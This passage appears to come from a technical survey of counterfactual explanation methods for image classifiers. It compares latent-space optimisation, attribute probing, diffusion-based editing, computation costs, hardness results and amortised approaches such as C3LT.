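| Steps of equal size in both coordinates | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Leaving out the penalty does not remove the problem. Plain gradient steps on this logit move along (3, 2.9) and end at the L2 solution, whichever units are used. The last row of the table shows the result for Adam, the optimiser that Lenkiewicz and colleagues used. Adam divides each coordinate's gradient by its recent size, so all coordinates move at about the same speed as long as the gradients are steady. If the logit were 3z₁ + 0.029z₂, Adam would move both coordinates by about 0.99, even though z₁ would account for 99% of the effect. The size of a coordinate's change under Adam can therefore be a very poor measure of its influence.

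An L1 penalty may also fail to produce a short list if the search stops too early. With a small λ, the first steps move both coordinates in roughly the ratio 3 to 2.9. The penalty pulls z₂ back to zero only slowly, after the logit has risen far enough. A search that stops as soon as the class flips will therefore report changes close to 0.52 and 0.50. Clarity, the method of Theobald and colleagues, combines an L1 distance between codes with a similar stopping rule, ending the search once the target class reaches a set probability. Ordinary gradient steps also rarely land on exactly zero, so a program needs an extra rule to remove very small changes.

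The units problem has a partial solution. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divided each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies. The distance becomes

d = Σᵢ |Δᵢ| / MADᵢ

Doubling the units of z₂ also halves its deviation, so the distance stays the same. Balasubramanian and colleagues applied this distance to pixels, and the share of changed pixels fell from 77.5% to 38.4%. Applied to latent coordinates, the distance would favour those that have a large effect when they change by a typical amount. If z₂ varies twice as much as z₁ across the reference images, the penalty selects z₂, this time for a reason a reader can understand. The list then depends on the choice of reference images, but that choice is easier to defend than an arbitrary unit.

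After the search, a program can also rank the coordinates by their effect. It resets one coordinate at a time to its original value, generates the image again and records how much the logit changes. In the first row of the table, resetting z₁ lowers the logit by 1.55 and resetting z₂ lowers it by 1.45. This is probing from the edited image, where joint effects are present. In the leaf example, resetting either s2 or s3 would undo most of the drop. The choice of units doesn't affect these changes in the logit, but it still affects which edited image the search finds.

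A second search can reveal near-ties such as the one between z₁ and z₂. The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) of Bender and colleagues produces several counterfactuals for one image and prevents each from repeating earlier changes. In the example, forbidding changes to z₁ would lead the L1 search to z₂, with a change only 3% larger. On portraits, SCE lowered a classifier's score for "blond" in two ways, by darkening the hair and by altering features associated with gender, which suggests that the classifier relied on both.

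### Searching along directions with known meaning

A short list of coordinates is of little use if nobody can say what the coordinates do. Li and colleagues deal with this before the search begins, by restricting it to changes with a known meaning. To find changes to the mouth, they mask out the rest of the generated face and compute the Jacobian J, a table of the rates at which each remaining pixel changes with each coordinate. A small step α along a direction n of length 1 changes the masked image by approximately

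α² · nᵀJᵀJn

measured as the sum of squared pixel differences. The eigenvectors of JᵀJ with large eigenvalues are the directions that change the mouth most, and those with eigenvalues near zero hardly change it. Li and colleagues repeat the calculation for everything outside the mouth and keep the directions that hardly change it. Among these they look for the ones that change the mouth most.

For example, if the brightness of the mouth is 2u₁ + u₂ and that of the rest of the face is u₁ + u₂, changing either coordinate alone affects both regions. Raising u₁ by 1 and lowering u₂ by 1 brightens the mouth by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the direction (1, −1) controls the mouth alone. The calculation can replace brightness with the output of a network that locates points along the eyes, lips and jaw. Li and colleagues used such points to separate the shape of a feature from its colour.

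The counterfactual search then proceeds as usual, except that it projects every gradient onto the chosen subspace. The feature that a direction controls may have little effect on the logit, even when each coordinate involved has a strong effect by itself. In the earlier example, z₁ and z₂ both have strong effects, but a step of 1 along (1, −1) raises the logit by only 3 − 2.9 = 0.1. If that is the only permitted direction, raising the logit by 3 would take 30 steps, probably far outside the range of realistic images.

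Li and colleagues constructed 12 such subspaces and searched some of them for changes that raised the score of a classifier trained to predict "attractive" on CelebA. The search produced larger, darker eyes in the eye subspaces and redder lips in the lip-colour subspace. These results depend on the classifier, its training labels and how well the subspaces isolate each feature. Li and colleagues treated eigenvalues below 0.1% to 1% of the largest as zero, but some edits still affected other parts of the face, which can add to the intended change or work against it. The named subspaces also make up only a small part of the latent space, so the search cannot find an influential feature for which nobody defined a subspace.

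*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, from 2023, defines the directions in words. The user lists attributes such as "bangs" or "lipstick". CLIP, a network that matches images with text, helps convert each one into a direction in StyleSpace, by testing which channels move the image towards the description. The edited code is

s + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

where d₁ to dₖ are the directions and the search adjusts only the k weights. The objective also includes a term that keeps the attribute under examination fixed. Without it, the easiest way to change the output of a glasses classifier would be to add or remove glasses.

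To rank the attributes, the method optimises one weight at a time and averages the resulting change in the classifier's probability over many images. It displays the results in a bar chart labelled with attribute names, which are much more useful to a reader than a list of channel numbers. One test used an age classifier trained on a deliberately biased dataset, in which nearly all the young people had bangs and nearly all the others did not. The method ranked bangs highest. This shows that it can detect a strong, deliberately created bias when the attribute is on the list, which is easier than finding an unknown bias.

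When the search adjusted several weights together, its success depended on which attributes the user listed. For perceived age, the flip rate rose from 62.0% to 91.0% as the user added beard, smiling and lipstick to the original attributes. For a classifier of big lips, it rose from 83.5% to 96.3% with beard and smiling, then fell to 94.1% when the user added lipstick. Adding an attribute cannot remove a solution, because the search can set the new weight to zero. The fall therefore suggests that the search missed edits it could have found, or that the samples of images differed.

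Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, assign attribute names only after the search. Their search repeats plain gradient steps, with no penalty or restriction, until the classifier's prediction reaches a target of 0.75 for images that started below 0.5 and 0.25 for the others. They used StyleGAN3, a successor of StyleGAN2. They call its latent space StyleSpace but give it 512 dimensions, which is the size of W. To name what changed, they trained a simple model for each CelebA attribute, such as lipstick or grey hair, to predict the attribute from the latent code. An attribute's score is its predicted value after the edit minus the value before.

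These scores are also a form of projection. Each model is a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the code, with weights wₐ, and converts it into a probability. Before that conversion, the change in the attribute is wₐ · (z′ − z), so the score depends only on how far the code has moved along the attribute's own direction. These directions can overlap. If the lipstick and make-up directions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8, moving the code by 1 along the lipstick direction also moves it by 0.8 along the make-up direction.

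Make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the top-scoring attributes for youth, attractiveness and femininity, averaged over 100 counterfactuals for each classifier. The scores measure what changed in the edit, not how much each change contributed to the prediction. If lipstick disappears when a face moves from "female" to "male", its score is strongly negative whether or not the classifier uses lipstick. The scores can also miss visible changes, as in one gender counterfactual where the hair became much shorter but no score reflected it because CelebA has no label for hair length.

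Goldwasser and Hooker suggest that future work project every gradient step onto the subspace spanned by the attribute directions. The labelled attributes would then account for the entire edit, as the named directions do in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, but the search could no longer find anything outside those attributes.

### Plateaus and local minima

The search depends on the gradient at every step, and the gradient can be close to zero or point the wrong way. Converting logits into probabilities is a common cause of near-zero gradients. If the desired class in a two-class problem has a logit of −6, its probability p is about 0.25%. The slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit, so a search that maximises the probability starts with a gradient about 400 times smaller than one that maximises the logit. A cross-entropy loss, −ln p, avoids this because its slope is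 (1 − p) times that of the logit, or 99.75% of it, but it doesn't help where the logit itself is flat.

Theobald and colleagues describe a different problem, the plateau effect. A classifier learns from real images, most of which clearly belong to one class, so its probability for a class stays near 0 or 1 except in the gap between classes, where it climbs steeply. The gap is even narrower in the latent space because the generator rarely produces images that fall in it. A search can therefore cross the gap in a few steps and stop at a high target probability while the image still looks ambiguous. In their tests on handwritten digits, a version of REVISE turned a zero into something between a zero and a nine. A change vector from such a search may show which coordinates moved the image across the boundary, but not which ones would make it a convincing example of the new class.

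Clarity avoids the plateau by training a group of classifiers directly on latent codes, where the probability changes more gradually. On the digits, accuracy was only slightly lower (98% against 99%). But the resulting counterfactuals explain the new classifiers. Theobald and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot be applied to an existing classifier that takes images as input, which is usually the one that needs explaining.

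A gradient search can also get stuck at a local optimum. Suppose the logit along one coordinate is z + 0.3·sin(20z), a steady rise with a small ripple. A search that starts at 0 and takes small steps stops at z ≈ 0.087, where the first ripple peaks and the logit has risen by only 0.38. Anyone who measured influence by the size of this change would conclude that the coordinate hardly matters. A probe that moves z straight from 0 to 3 skips the ripples and finds a rise of about 3. With several coordinates, where a search gets stuck can also depend on where it started.

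The optimiser can create a similar problem. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* compared ordinary gradient steps with signed steps, which use only the sign of each weight's gradient and move every weight by the same fixed amount. Signed steps produced images closer to the originals but flipped fewer predictions (50.2% against 67.2% for perceived age, and 25.1% against 36.3% for moustaches). They often oscillated around a local minimum. The proposed explanation is that fixed steps confine the weights to a grid, so the search cannot settle on a solution between grid points.

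### Smoothing the gradient

In the ripple example, averaging the slope over one full ripple removes the sine term and leaves a slope of 1 everywhere, so the search would move steadily towards larger z. SCE applies this idea to image classifiers. Averaging the gradient over many nearby images at every step would be slow, so Bender and colleagues train a second classifier, the surrogate, to imitate the original with smoother outputs. The search follows the surrogate's gradient but still uses the original classifier to decide when the class has changed.

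Bender and colleagues tested the effect of smoothing in their method, SCE, on artificial images of a square against a plain background, with a classifier that had learned to rely on the background. SCE flipped the prediction for every image with smoothing, but for only 2% without it. This result comes from one simple dataset, and smoothing does not always raise the flip rate. On microscope images of tissue, SCE flipped 53% of the predictions, while DiME, a diffusion method without smoothing, flipped 93%. Bender and colleagues then checked whether the successful edits also changed the prediction of a second model, trained separately to imitate the original. All of SCE's did, but only 44.6% of DiME's. Counting only the edits that passed this check, SCE succeeded on 53% of the images and DiME on about 41%.

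Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, adapted the approach to large pretrained generators such as Stable Diffusion 3, so it no longer needs a generator trained on the same kind of images. Their objective uses both penalties:

β · ℓ(f̂(G(ẑ)), y′) + λ₁‖z′ − z‖₁ + λ₂‖z′ − z‖₂

Here f̂ is the surrogate and ẑ is an estimate of the noise-free code, which the search needs because these generators work by removing noise. The surrogate learns to match the original classifier's probabilities. If the training program blends two images half and half, the surrogate should also give a blend of their labels. The program softens the labels, for example from 1 to 0.95, to discourage extreme logits. It also trains the surrogate on adversarial examples so that tiny changes to an image do not change the output much.

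The surrogate also replaces the usual ReLU activation, which outputs zero for every negative input, with LeakyReLU and Softplus. LeakyReLU has a small slope for negative inputs instead of a zero slope, so the gradient does not vanish there. Softplus is a smooth curve, so its gradient is continuous everywhere. Zeid and Bender write that the replacement makes the gradient continuous everywhere, but LeakyReLU still has a kink at zero.

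For a classifier of blond hair, they compared several sources for the gradient. The first column below gives the share of all images on which the edit flipped a smoothed classifier's prediction. The second gives the same share, counting only edits that also flipped the original classifier's prediction.

| Source of the gradient | Flips the smoothed classifier | Share of successful edits that flip both |
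|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 28.0% | 44.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 36.0% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 56.0% | 80.0% |
| Smoothed surrogate | 72.0% | 86.7% |

The comparison favours the surrogate because Zeid and Bender trained the smoothed classifier that judges the edits in much the same way as the surrogate that guides the search, so edits that raise one's score are likely to raise the other's. The SmoothGrad result is more persuasive because SmoothGrad uses no surrogate. It averages the original classifier's gradient over noisy copies of the image, and it raised the second figure from 44.4% to 80.0%. Smoothing itself seems to steer the search away from many adversarial edits. But if the original classifier does respond to fine ripples, a search on a smoothed version will not reveal it.

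Even with an L1 penalty, SCE-LITE-HQ does not produce a list of features. For a 1024 × 1024 pixel image, the latent code of Stable Diffusion 3 is a 128 × 128 grid with 16 numbers at each position, or 262,144 in all. Each number describes a small patch of the image. Keeping most of them unchanged confines the edit to part of the image, whereas keeping most StyleSpace channels unchanged can confine it to a feature such as grey hair.

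### How diffusion models search

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. If x₀ is a clean image and ε is random noise, the noisy image at level t is

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

where αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the level rises. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step. To edit a photograph, a program adds a moderate amount of noise, which hides the details but keeps the overall structure, and then influences how the model fills the details back in.

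Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiME, which lets the classifier guide this process. The difficulty is that an ordinary classifier has only seen clean images, so its response to a noisy one means little. DiME therefore works as follows:

1. Add noise to the photograph up to level 60 of 200.
2. From the current noisy image, run the diffusion model all the way to a clean image.
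3. Score the clean image and compute the gradient of a loss that combines the desired class with similarity to the photograph.
4. Return to the noisy image and remove one level of noise, shifting the result against the gradient.
5. Repeat from the second step until no noise is left.

If the final image has not changed class, DiME starts again with a larger weight on the classifier, trying 8, 10 and then 15. The gradient in the third step is taken with respect to the clean image, but the fourth step changes the noisy one. Converting the gradient exactly would require backpropagating through the whole denoising run, which takes too much memory, so DiME multiplies it by 1/√αₜ instead. This factor follows from the noise formula when ε stays fixed.

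The second step is wasteful, since DiME generates a complete image only to compute one gradient. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) introduces FastDiME, which replaces this step with an estimate. The diffusion model predicts the noise in the current image, and the formula above then gives x₀ directly. If αₜ is 0.64, a noisy pixel has the value 0.7 and the predicted noise is 0.5, the clean value is (0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.5. The result is an estimate of the average clean image, so it lacks some detail but varies less from step to step. FastDiME also marks the regions where the estimate differs most from the photograph and restores everything outside them at each step. *MaskDiME* (2026) extends this with two masks that adapt during the search, guided by the classifier's gradient.

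*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) notes that the gradient of an ordinary classifier is noisy even on clean images. DVCE, a separate method from 2022, deals with this noise by combining that gradient with one from a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) introduced ACE a year after DiME. ACE is closer to latent optimisation, although it adjusts pixels. Before each query to the classifier, it adds a little noise to the image and uses the diffusion model to remove it, which erases most adversarial patterns. The classifier scores this filtered image, and the gradient passes back through the classifier and the diffusion model to the pixels. After 50 steps, ACE marks the areas that changed most, restores the original photograph everywhere else and uses the diffusion model to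 blend the two.

All these methods return an edited image, and some also return a mask. None returns a short list of coordinates, because the numbers they adjust have no lasting meaning. A noisy colour image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 numbers, each belonging to one pixel, and DiME adjusts a new set at each of its 60 levels. Subtracting the first image from the last shows which pixels changed, but no single number corresponds to "smile" or "grey hair". Goldwasser and Hooker point out that the latent space of a standard diffusion model usually has as many dimensions as the image. They name two exceptions, latent diffusion models and diffusion autoencoders, which use more compact codes.

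An L1 penalty on the pixels can make an edit more local without reducing the number of features it changes, as the results for ACE show. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie found that L1 gave more local edits than L2. They used a separate network to count how many of the 40 CelebA attributes changed in each smile edit. At 256 × 256 pixels, the L1 version changed fewer attributes on average, 1.56 against 1.87 for L2. At 128 × 128, it changed more, 2.94 against 2.77.

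People therefore have to name the features by looking at the images. After browsing ACE's edits, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie suspected that an age classifier responded to frowning and a smile classifier to high cheekbones. They photographed one person with and without a frown, and the predicted age group changed. The smile classifier labelled a person with high cheekbones as "smiling" when the person was not. These checks used real photographs, so the generator could not have caused the results, but they covered only a few pictures. Goldwasser and Hooker's attribute scores could automate the naming for features covered by the available labels, since their method works with counterfactuals from any source. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) still describes being able to inspect which concepts led to a counterfactual as an ideal.

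## How much computation do the searches take?

Nearly all the computation in either search goes into running the generator and the classifier. A forward pass is one run from a code to an image to a logit. The number of passes does not depend on the hardware, so it is a good starting point for comparing how much computation the searches take, although each pass takes longer with a larger generator. Probing a full StyleSpace over a few hundred images takes millions of passes, while optimisation takes thousands. The difference in running time can be much smaller, and training the generator often takes longer than the search.

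### Passes for probing

AttFind moves every coordinate in two directions on every image. With K coordinates and N images, it needs 2KN forward passes, plus one for each unedited image. For the 9,088 coordinates of a full-resolution StyleGAN2 and 250 images, this gives

2 × 9,088 × 250 = 4,544,000

Leaving out the 3,040 coordinates that only change colours would reduce the number of passes to 3,024,000. Using fewer images would also reduce it, but would make the averages less reliable.

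A program that followed the algorithm printed in *Explaining in Style* literally would need far more passes, because the measurements are inside the loop and every round generates the edited images again. Ten rounds would take 45,417,500 passes if no image dropped out. The repetition is unnecessary because the measurements are the same in every round. All 4,544,000 results fit into about 18 megabytes, and a program that stores them can also try other thresholds without running the generator again.

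Subset selection cannot reuse the stored results, because each edit builds on the previous ones. With ten coordinates from AttFind, whose directions are already known, it needs at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 passes per image. If it searched all 9,088 coordinates in both directions, each choice would take about 18,000 passes. Testing all pairs of feature-map coordinates on a single image would take 73 million passes, 16 times as many as AttFind needs for 250 images.

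### Passes for optimisation

Each optimisation step consists of a forward pass and a backward pass, which computes the gradient for all the coordinates at once. A search of T steps therefore needs T forward and T backward passes per image, whether the code has 512 coordinates or 9,088. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, allow up to 50 steps. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals* (2026) allows at most 25 in the first of its two stages, which locates the region to edit. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so 50 steps take about as much arithmetic as 150 forward passes, compared with 18,176 forward passes for probing the same image.

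This advantage depends on access to the classifier's gradient. A program with only the classifier's scores would have to estimate the gradient by changing each coordinate slightly and generating the image again each time. Fifty steps would take about 454,000 passes per image, 25 times as many as probing takes.

Backward passes also need more memory, because the program has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass. The last layer of a full-resolution StyleGAN2 produces 32 feature maps of 1024 × 1024 numbers, which take up 134 megabytes. A program that only runs forward can discard each result once the next layer has used it. Diffusion methods can have the same problem. Weng and colleagues describe the computation and memory needed by GMD, which backpropagates through the denoising network, and *MaskDiME* reports high memory use for ACE.

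Optimisation takes fewer passes than probing, but it produces an edited image rather than a ranking of the coordinates. Ranking them by resetting each one in the edited image takes up to 9,088 more passes per image, about 60 times the computation of the search itself. With this step included, optimisation takes about half as much computation as probing.

### Using gradients to choose what to probe

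Gradients can shorten the list of coordinates before probing begins. Multiplying each coordinate's gradient by the planned change aᵢ gives a first-order estimate of its effect on the logit, and one forward and one backward pass per image are enough for all K coordinates. The estimate for the opposite direction has the same size and the opposite sign. A program can average the absolute estimates over the images and fully probe only the highest-scoring coordinates. Without absolute values, a coordinate that raises the logit on some images and lowers it on others could average out to zero. Multiplying by aᵢ keeps the ranking from depending on each coordinate's units.

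The table compares the costs for 250 images and 9,088 coordinates. It leaves out the single pass for each unedited image.

| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, with new measurements in each of ten rounds | 45,417,500 | 0 |
| Probing, with stored measurements | 4,544,000 | 0 |
| Optimisation for 50 steps, then resetting every coordinate | 2,284,500 | 12,500 |
| Gradient estimate, then probing the top 200 coordinates | 100,250 | 250 |
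| Optimisation for 50 steps, without a ranking | 12,500 | 12,500 |

The shortlist cuts the computation for probing by a factor of about 45, but a coordinate on a flat stretch of the curve would rank far too low unless it was on a steeper stretch in enough other images. Averaging the gradient over 20 slightly altered copies of each code would help with small ripples and flat spots. This would take about as much computation as 15,000 forward passes, still well below the 100,000 for probing the shortlist.

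Another safeguard is to probe a random sample of the rejected coordinates. Suppose a program probes 200 of them, which takes another 100,000 passes, and none has more influence than the weakest coordinate on the shortlist. With 95% confidence, at most about 1.5% of the 8,888 rejected coordinates do, but that could still be more than 130 coordinates. A shortlist is therefore a way to find strong coordinates with little computation, but it is poor evidence that the other coordinates don't affect the classifier.

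### From passes to hours

In their 2022 replication of StylEx, van de Geijn and colleagues report that AttFind took about a minute for one 32 × 32 image with a latent code of 514 numbers. If the search changed each number in both directions, it made 1,028 passes, or about 17 a second. At that rate, 4,544,000 passes would take about 74 hours.

The real figure could be much higher or much lower. A 1024 × 1024 image has 1,024 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 one, so every pass would involve far more arithmetic. But tiny images leave most of a graphics processor (GPU) idle, especially if the program generates them one at a time. Van de Geijn and colleagues also trained their model on an Nvidia K80, a GPU from 2014, and current ones are many times faster.

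The rate of 17 passes a second is uncertain because AttFind normally changes style values, not the numbers in the latent code. A standard StyleGAN2 for 32 × 32 images has 5,632 style values. If the minute covered all of them, the rate was about 188 passes a second. At that speed, the large search would take less than seven hours.

Probing is also easy to run in parallel because no measurement depends on another, so eight GPUs can finish in about an eighth of the time. A program can save further computation by storing the output of the generator's early layers, which stays the same when only a later layer's style value changes. Optimisation can process several images in parallel, but the steps for each image must run in order.

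### Training the generator

Training StylEx probably takes longer than the search. Lang's team told van de Geijn and colleagues, who replicated the work, that training took about a week on 8 GPUs, or roughly 1,344 GPU-hours. This is about 18 times the 74 hours estimated for the search, although the two figures come from different hardware. According to the replication, the original face model worked at 256 × 256 pixels and trained for 250,000 steps. Van de Geijn and colleagues trained a much smaller model, on handwritten eights and nines at 32 × 32 pixels, for 50,000 steps, which took nine hours on one GPU.

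StylEx has to repeat this training for every classifier, whereas an ordinary generator needs training only once for each kind of image and can then be used with any number of classifiers. The extra training barely raised the flip rates for faces but raised them greatly for retinal scans, so it makes sense to try an existing generator first and check whether it can produce images that the classifier assigns to each class.

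### Timings on medical images

Geiger and colleagues timed the search separately from generating further images. They searched for a healthy version of each diseased scan to use as the starting point for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path. Their generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder and a decoder trained together so that codes near a real one also give plausible images. The search adjusted the code until the classifier gave the healthy class a probability of 99%, or for at most 50 steps. The manometry images in the table are pressure recordings from the oesophagus. All the times are for one Nvidia L40S GPU.

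| | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the VAE | 33 min | 65 min | 28 min |
| Search and one image | 2.44 s | 0.06 s | 2.15 s |
| Search and 50 images | 2.47 s | 0.07 s | 2.18 s |

The 50 images come from codes close to the one the search found, so they need no further searching. On the manometry data, the 49 additional images took 0.03 seconds, or about 0.6 milliseconds each. The search took at least 49 milliseconds per step, since it had at most 50 steps. A step is slower partly because it includes the classifier and the backward pass, and partly because steps must run one after another, while a GPU can decode many images together.

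Probing can be practical even on a single image if the latent code is small and the generator is fast. If this VAE's latent code has 512 coordinates, as the listed settings indicate, probing one image would mean decoding 1,024 edited versions. At 0.6 milliseconds each, this would take about 0.6 seconds. Running the classifier would add to that, possibly making the total several times longer, but it might still be close to the 2.44 seconds for optimisation. Optimisation has a large advantage in the pass counts because StyleSpace has thousands of coordinates.

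The chest X-ray search was the fastest, about 40 times faster than the manometry search, probably because it stopped after very few steps. Stopping early does not necessarily mean that the result is good. Geiger and colleagues compared the edited scans with real healthy ones by measuring a Fréchet distance between the classifier's features for each group. Editing reduced the distance from 1,239.8 to 291.1 for brain scans, but only from 414.1 to 388.1 for chest X-rays. They also saw unrealistic or meaningless counterfactuals most often in the chest X-rays.

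Training took far longer than searching in these experiments. The manometry evaluation used 80 images, so searching all of them would take just over three minutes, compared with 33 minutes to train the VAE. Geiger and colleagues also trained diffusion models, which took 11 to 41 hours.

### The CLEAR benchmark

Zeng and colleagues compared the speed of their method, CLEAR, with that of several diffusion methods in changing the output of a smile classifier on 1,000 celebrity portraits of 256 × 256 pixels. Every method processed three images at a time on an AMD Instinct MI250X GPU with 64 gigabytes of memory. CLEAR was 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and 58.1 times faster than DiME. It also had the lowest Fréchet Inception Distance of the methods compared and used little memory at its peak.

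Much of DiME's computation goes into generating a complete image at each of its 60 noise levels, which takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps. FastDiME, which only estimates these images, needs about 60. Doubling the number of levels would double the work for FastDiME but roughly quadruple it for DiME. The benchmark figures imply that MaskDiME, which builds on FastDiME, was about 23 times faster than DiME, close to the roughly 30-fold difference in denoising steps.

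CLEAR uses flow matching, in which a network predicts the direction from a noisy code towards a clean one. It starts from a partly noisy code and takes 20 steps, each guided by the classifier. Doubling the number of steps to 40 left the flip rate almost unchanged (99.5%, compared with 99.6%) but raised the Fréchet distance from 2.18 to 3.66. Halving it to 10 lowered the flip rate to 90.1%. Working on compact codes does not guarantee speed. CLEAR was much faster than LDCE-txt, which also edits latent codes, and Zeng and colleagues point out that another latent method, ECED, loses part of its speed advantage because it adjusts the decoder for every image.

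Benchmarks like this one measure the time per image, but only edits that change the classifier's prediction help explain it. The time per successful counterfactual is the time per image divided by the flip rate. The two times are nearly equal for smiles, where DiME flipped 97.0% of the predictions and CLEAR 99.6%. They differ more for a classifier of everyday photographs, where the edits had to change the prediction from sorrel horse to zebra or the reverse. FastDiME flipped only 14% of those predictions, so each success took about seven times as long as a single attempt. All these methods return edited images, so the benchmark does not include the work of finding out which features or coordinates mattered.

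### Training, tuning and failed runs

The CLEAR timings cover only the generation of counterfactuals. CLEAR needs no training of its own because it uses published models, but for a kind of image without a suitable published model, someone would have to train one first. In *Text to Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie give the training time as "days" for their own DiME and ACE and for two earlier methods, DiVE and STEEX. Days of training can easily outweigh the seconds or minutes saved on each image, especially if only a few images need explaining.

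Tuning the search settings also takes computation. Zeng and colleagues tested two alternative values for each of CLEAR's five main settings, changing one setting at a time, and the flip rate ranged from 86.4% to 99.9%. If all these tests used the same images, they took 11.5 times as much computation as one run with the default settings. Testing every combination of three values for five settings would take 243 runs. CLEAR also sets the size of the editable region to 5% of the image for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for everyday photographs. A new classifier may well need its own tuning. Geiger and colleagues also chose their search settings after several runs, which the times in their tables do not include.

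Some training runs fail. Van de Geijn and colleagues found that the reconstruction error of their StylEx model could stay level for a long time before falling suddenly. In some runs it had still not fallen after 50,000 steps. They give no failure rate, but if half the runs failed, getting a working model would take twice as long on average as a single run. They did not search for better settings, partly because even small models took too long to train. The other replication, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, had to reconstruct the training code because the original was not available, which took labour that GPU time does not include.

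### Is there an efficient way to find the best counterfactual?

These searches find a counterfactual that works, but it may not be the smallest possible change. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews proven results on how hard the smallest change is to find. For a single decision tree, an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For neural networks with ReLU activations, deciding whether a change below a given size is enough is NP-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case of such a problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

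Artelt, Olsen and Tierney also prove that approximation is hard. They use the objective of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, which adds a penalty for missing the desired output to a penalty for the size of the change. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and binary inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, again unless P = NP.

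The proof relies on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. A ReLU unit can check the condition "a or b or not c" by computing max(0, c − a − b), where 1 means true and 0 means false. The result is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network adds up these units, one for each condition, and multiplies the sum by a huge number W. The desired output is 0. If the 3-SAT problem has a solution, the best counterfactual reaches 0 and incurs only the modest penalty for changing the inputs. If it has no solution, the output is at least W, and the squared error is at least W². An algorithm that could guarantee even a rough approximation would therefore reveal whether a solution exists.

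The searches in this field can still be practical, because this result concerns the worst case, and a network built to contain a logic puzzle may have little in common with a trained image classifier. Heuristics often find useful counterfactuals, and Artelt and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to aim for a good one instead of the best. The proof also assumes binary inputs, whereas latent coordinates vary continuously, which can make the problem easier. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, finding the smallest change is NP-complete with binary inputs but takes polynomial time with continuous inputs and straight-line distance. For general neural networks with continuous inputs, it is still largely unknown how hard it is to approximate the smallest change.

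AttFind's measurements avoid the problem because they cover one coordinate at a time, so their number grows in proportion to K. Subset selection comes closer to the problem because each coordinate either moves by its set amount or stays where it is, like a yes-or-no input. With ten candidate coordinates, a program can test all 1,024 combinations instead of searching greedily, which would take about a minute at 17 passes a second. With 40 candidates there are about a trillion combinations, so only a greedy search or another heuristic is practical.

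## Which methods avoid the search, and what do they give up?

An explanation rarely needs the smallest possible change, so a model can learn in advance to produce one that works. Amortised methods do most of the computation during training, so each later explanation needs little or no search. A network can learn to edit latent codes or to follow a path from one class to another. A single direction, found once, can be reused across a whole dataset. Training can also arrange the latent space so that chosen coordinates are influential from the start. Some of these methods identify the coordinates or directions involved, while others produce only an edited image.

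### A network that edits the code

Khorram and Li (2022), in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, replace the search with a small network g that maps an image's latent code z to the code of its counterfactual. For a classifier of handwritten digits, one such network turns fours into nines. Their method, C3LT, trains g on thousands of fours and leaves the classifier f and a pretrained generator G unchanged. The main penalty is −log p, where p is the probability that f assigns to "nine" for the image G(g(z)). Smaller penalties discourage large pixel changes and outputs that a discriminator can tell from real images.

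These penalties alone would allow g to turn every four into nearly the same nine. C3LT therefore trains a second network, h, to turn nines back into fours, and penalises the difference between z and h(g(z)). If all fours became the same nine, h could not recover the original, so g has to preserve details such as slant and stroke width. The mean change per pixel was 0.113 with the classification penalty alone. Adding the penalty on pixel changes reduced it to 0.076, and adding the penalty on the difference between z and h(g(z)) reduced it further to 0.069.

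Once trained, C3LT needs one pass through g and G. Khorram and Li measured 9.23 microseconds per digit, against 68.34 seconds for CEM, an older method that optimises each image separately. CEM therefore took about 7.4 million times as long, but the comparison favours C3LT because they timed it in batches of 256 and CEM on single images. A whole batch took about 2.4 milliseconds. Even if a single image took that long, C3LT would be about 29,000 times faster. It also reached the requested class for 99.9% of the digits, compared with 46.9% for CEM.

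Each trained network works for only one classifier and one pair of classes. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) point out in *CounterFlow* that the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, form 499,500 pairs. At one minute per pair, training for all of them would take 347 days. Khorram and Li trained C3LT on five ImageNet pairs, such as leopard and tiger, and used randomly drawn codes instead of real photographs.

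C3LT doesn't produce a short list of coordinates either. Khorram and Li compared the codes before and after the edit and found that most coordinates had changed, by about 0.2 on average. Finding out which of them matter would still require probing.

### One direction for a whole dataset

C3LT computes a different change for every image, but Sobieski and Biecek (2024) found in *Global Counterfactual Directions* that a single change can often work for all images. They used a diffusion autoencoder, which splits an image into a semantic code of about 512 numbers and a noise map as large as the image, which holds details such as the position of individual hairs. An edit moves the semantic code from z to z + αd, where d is the shared direction and α is the step size, and leaves the noise map unchanged.

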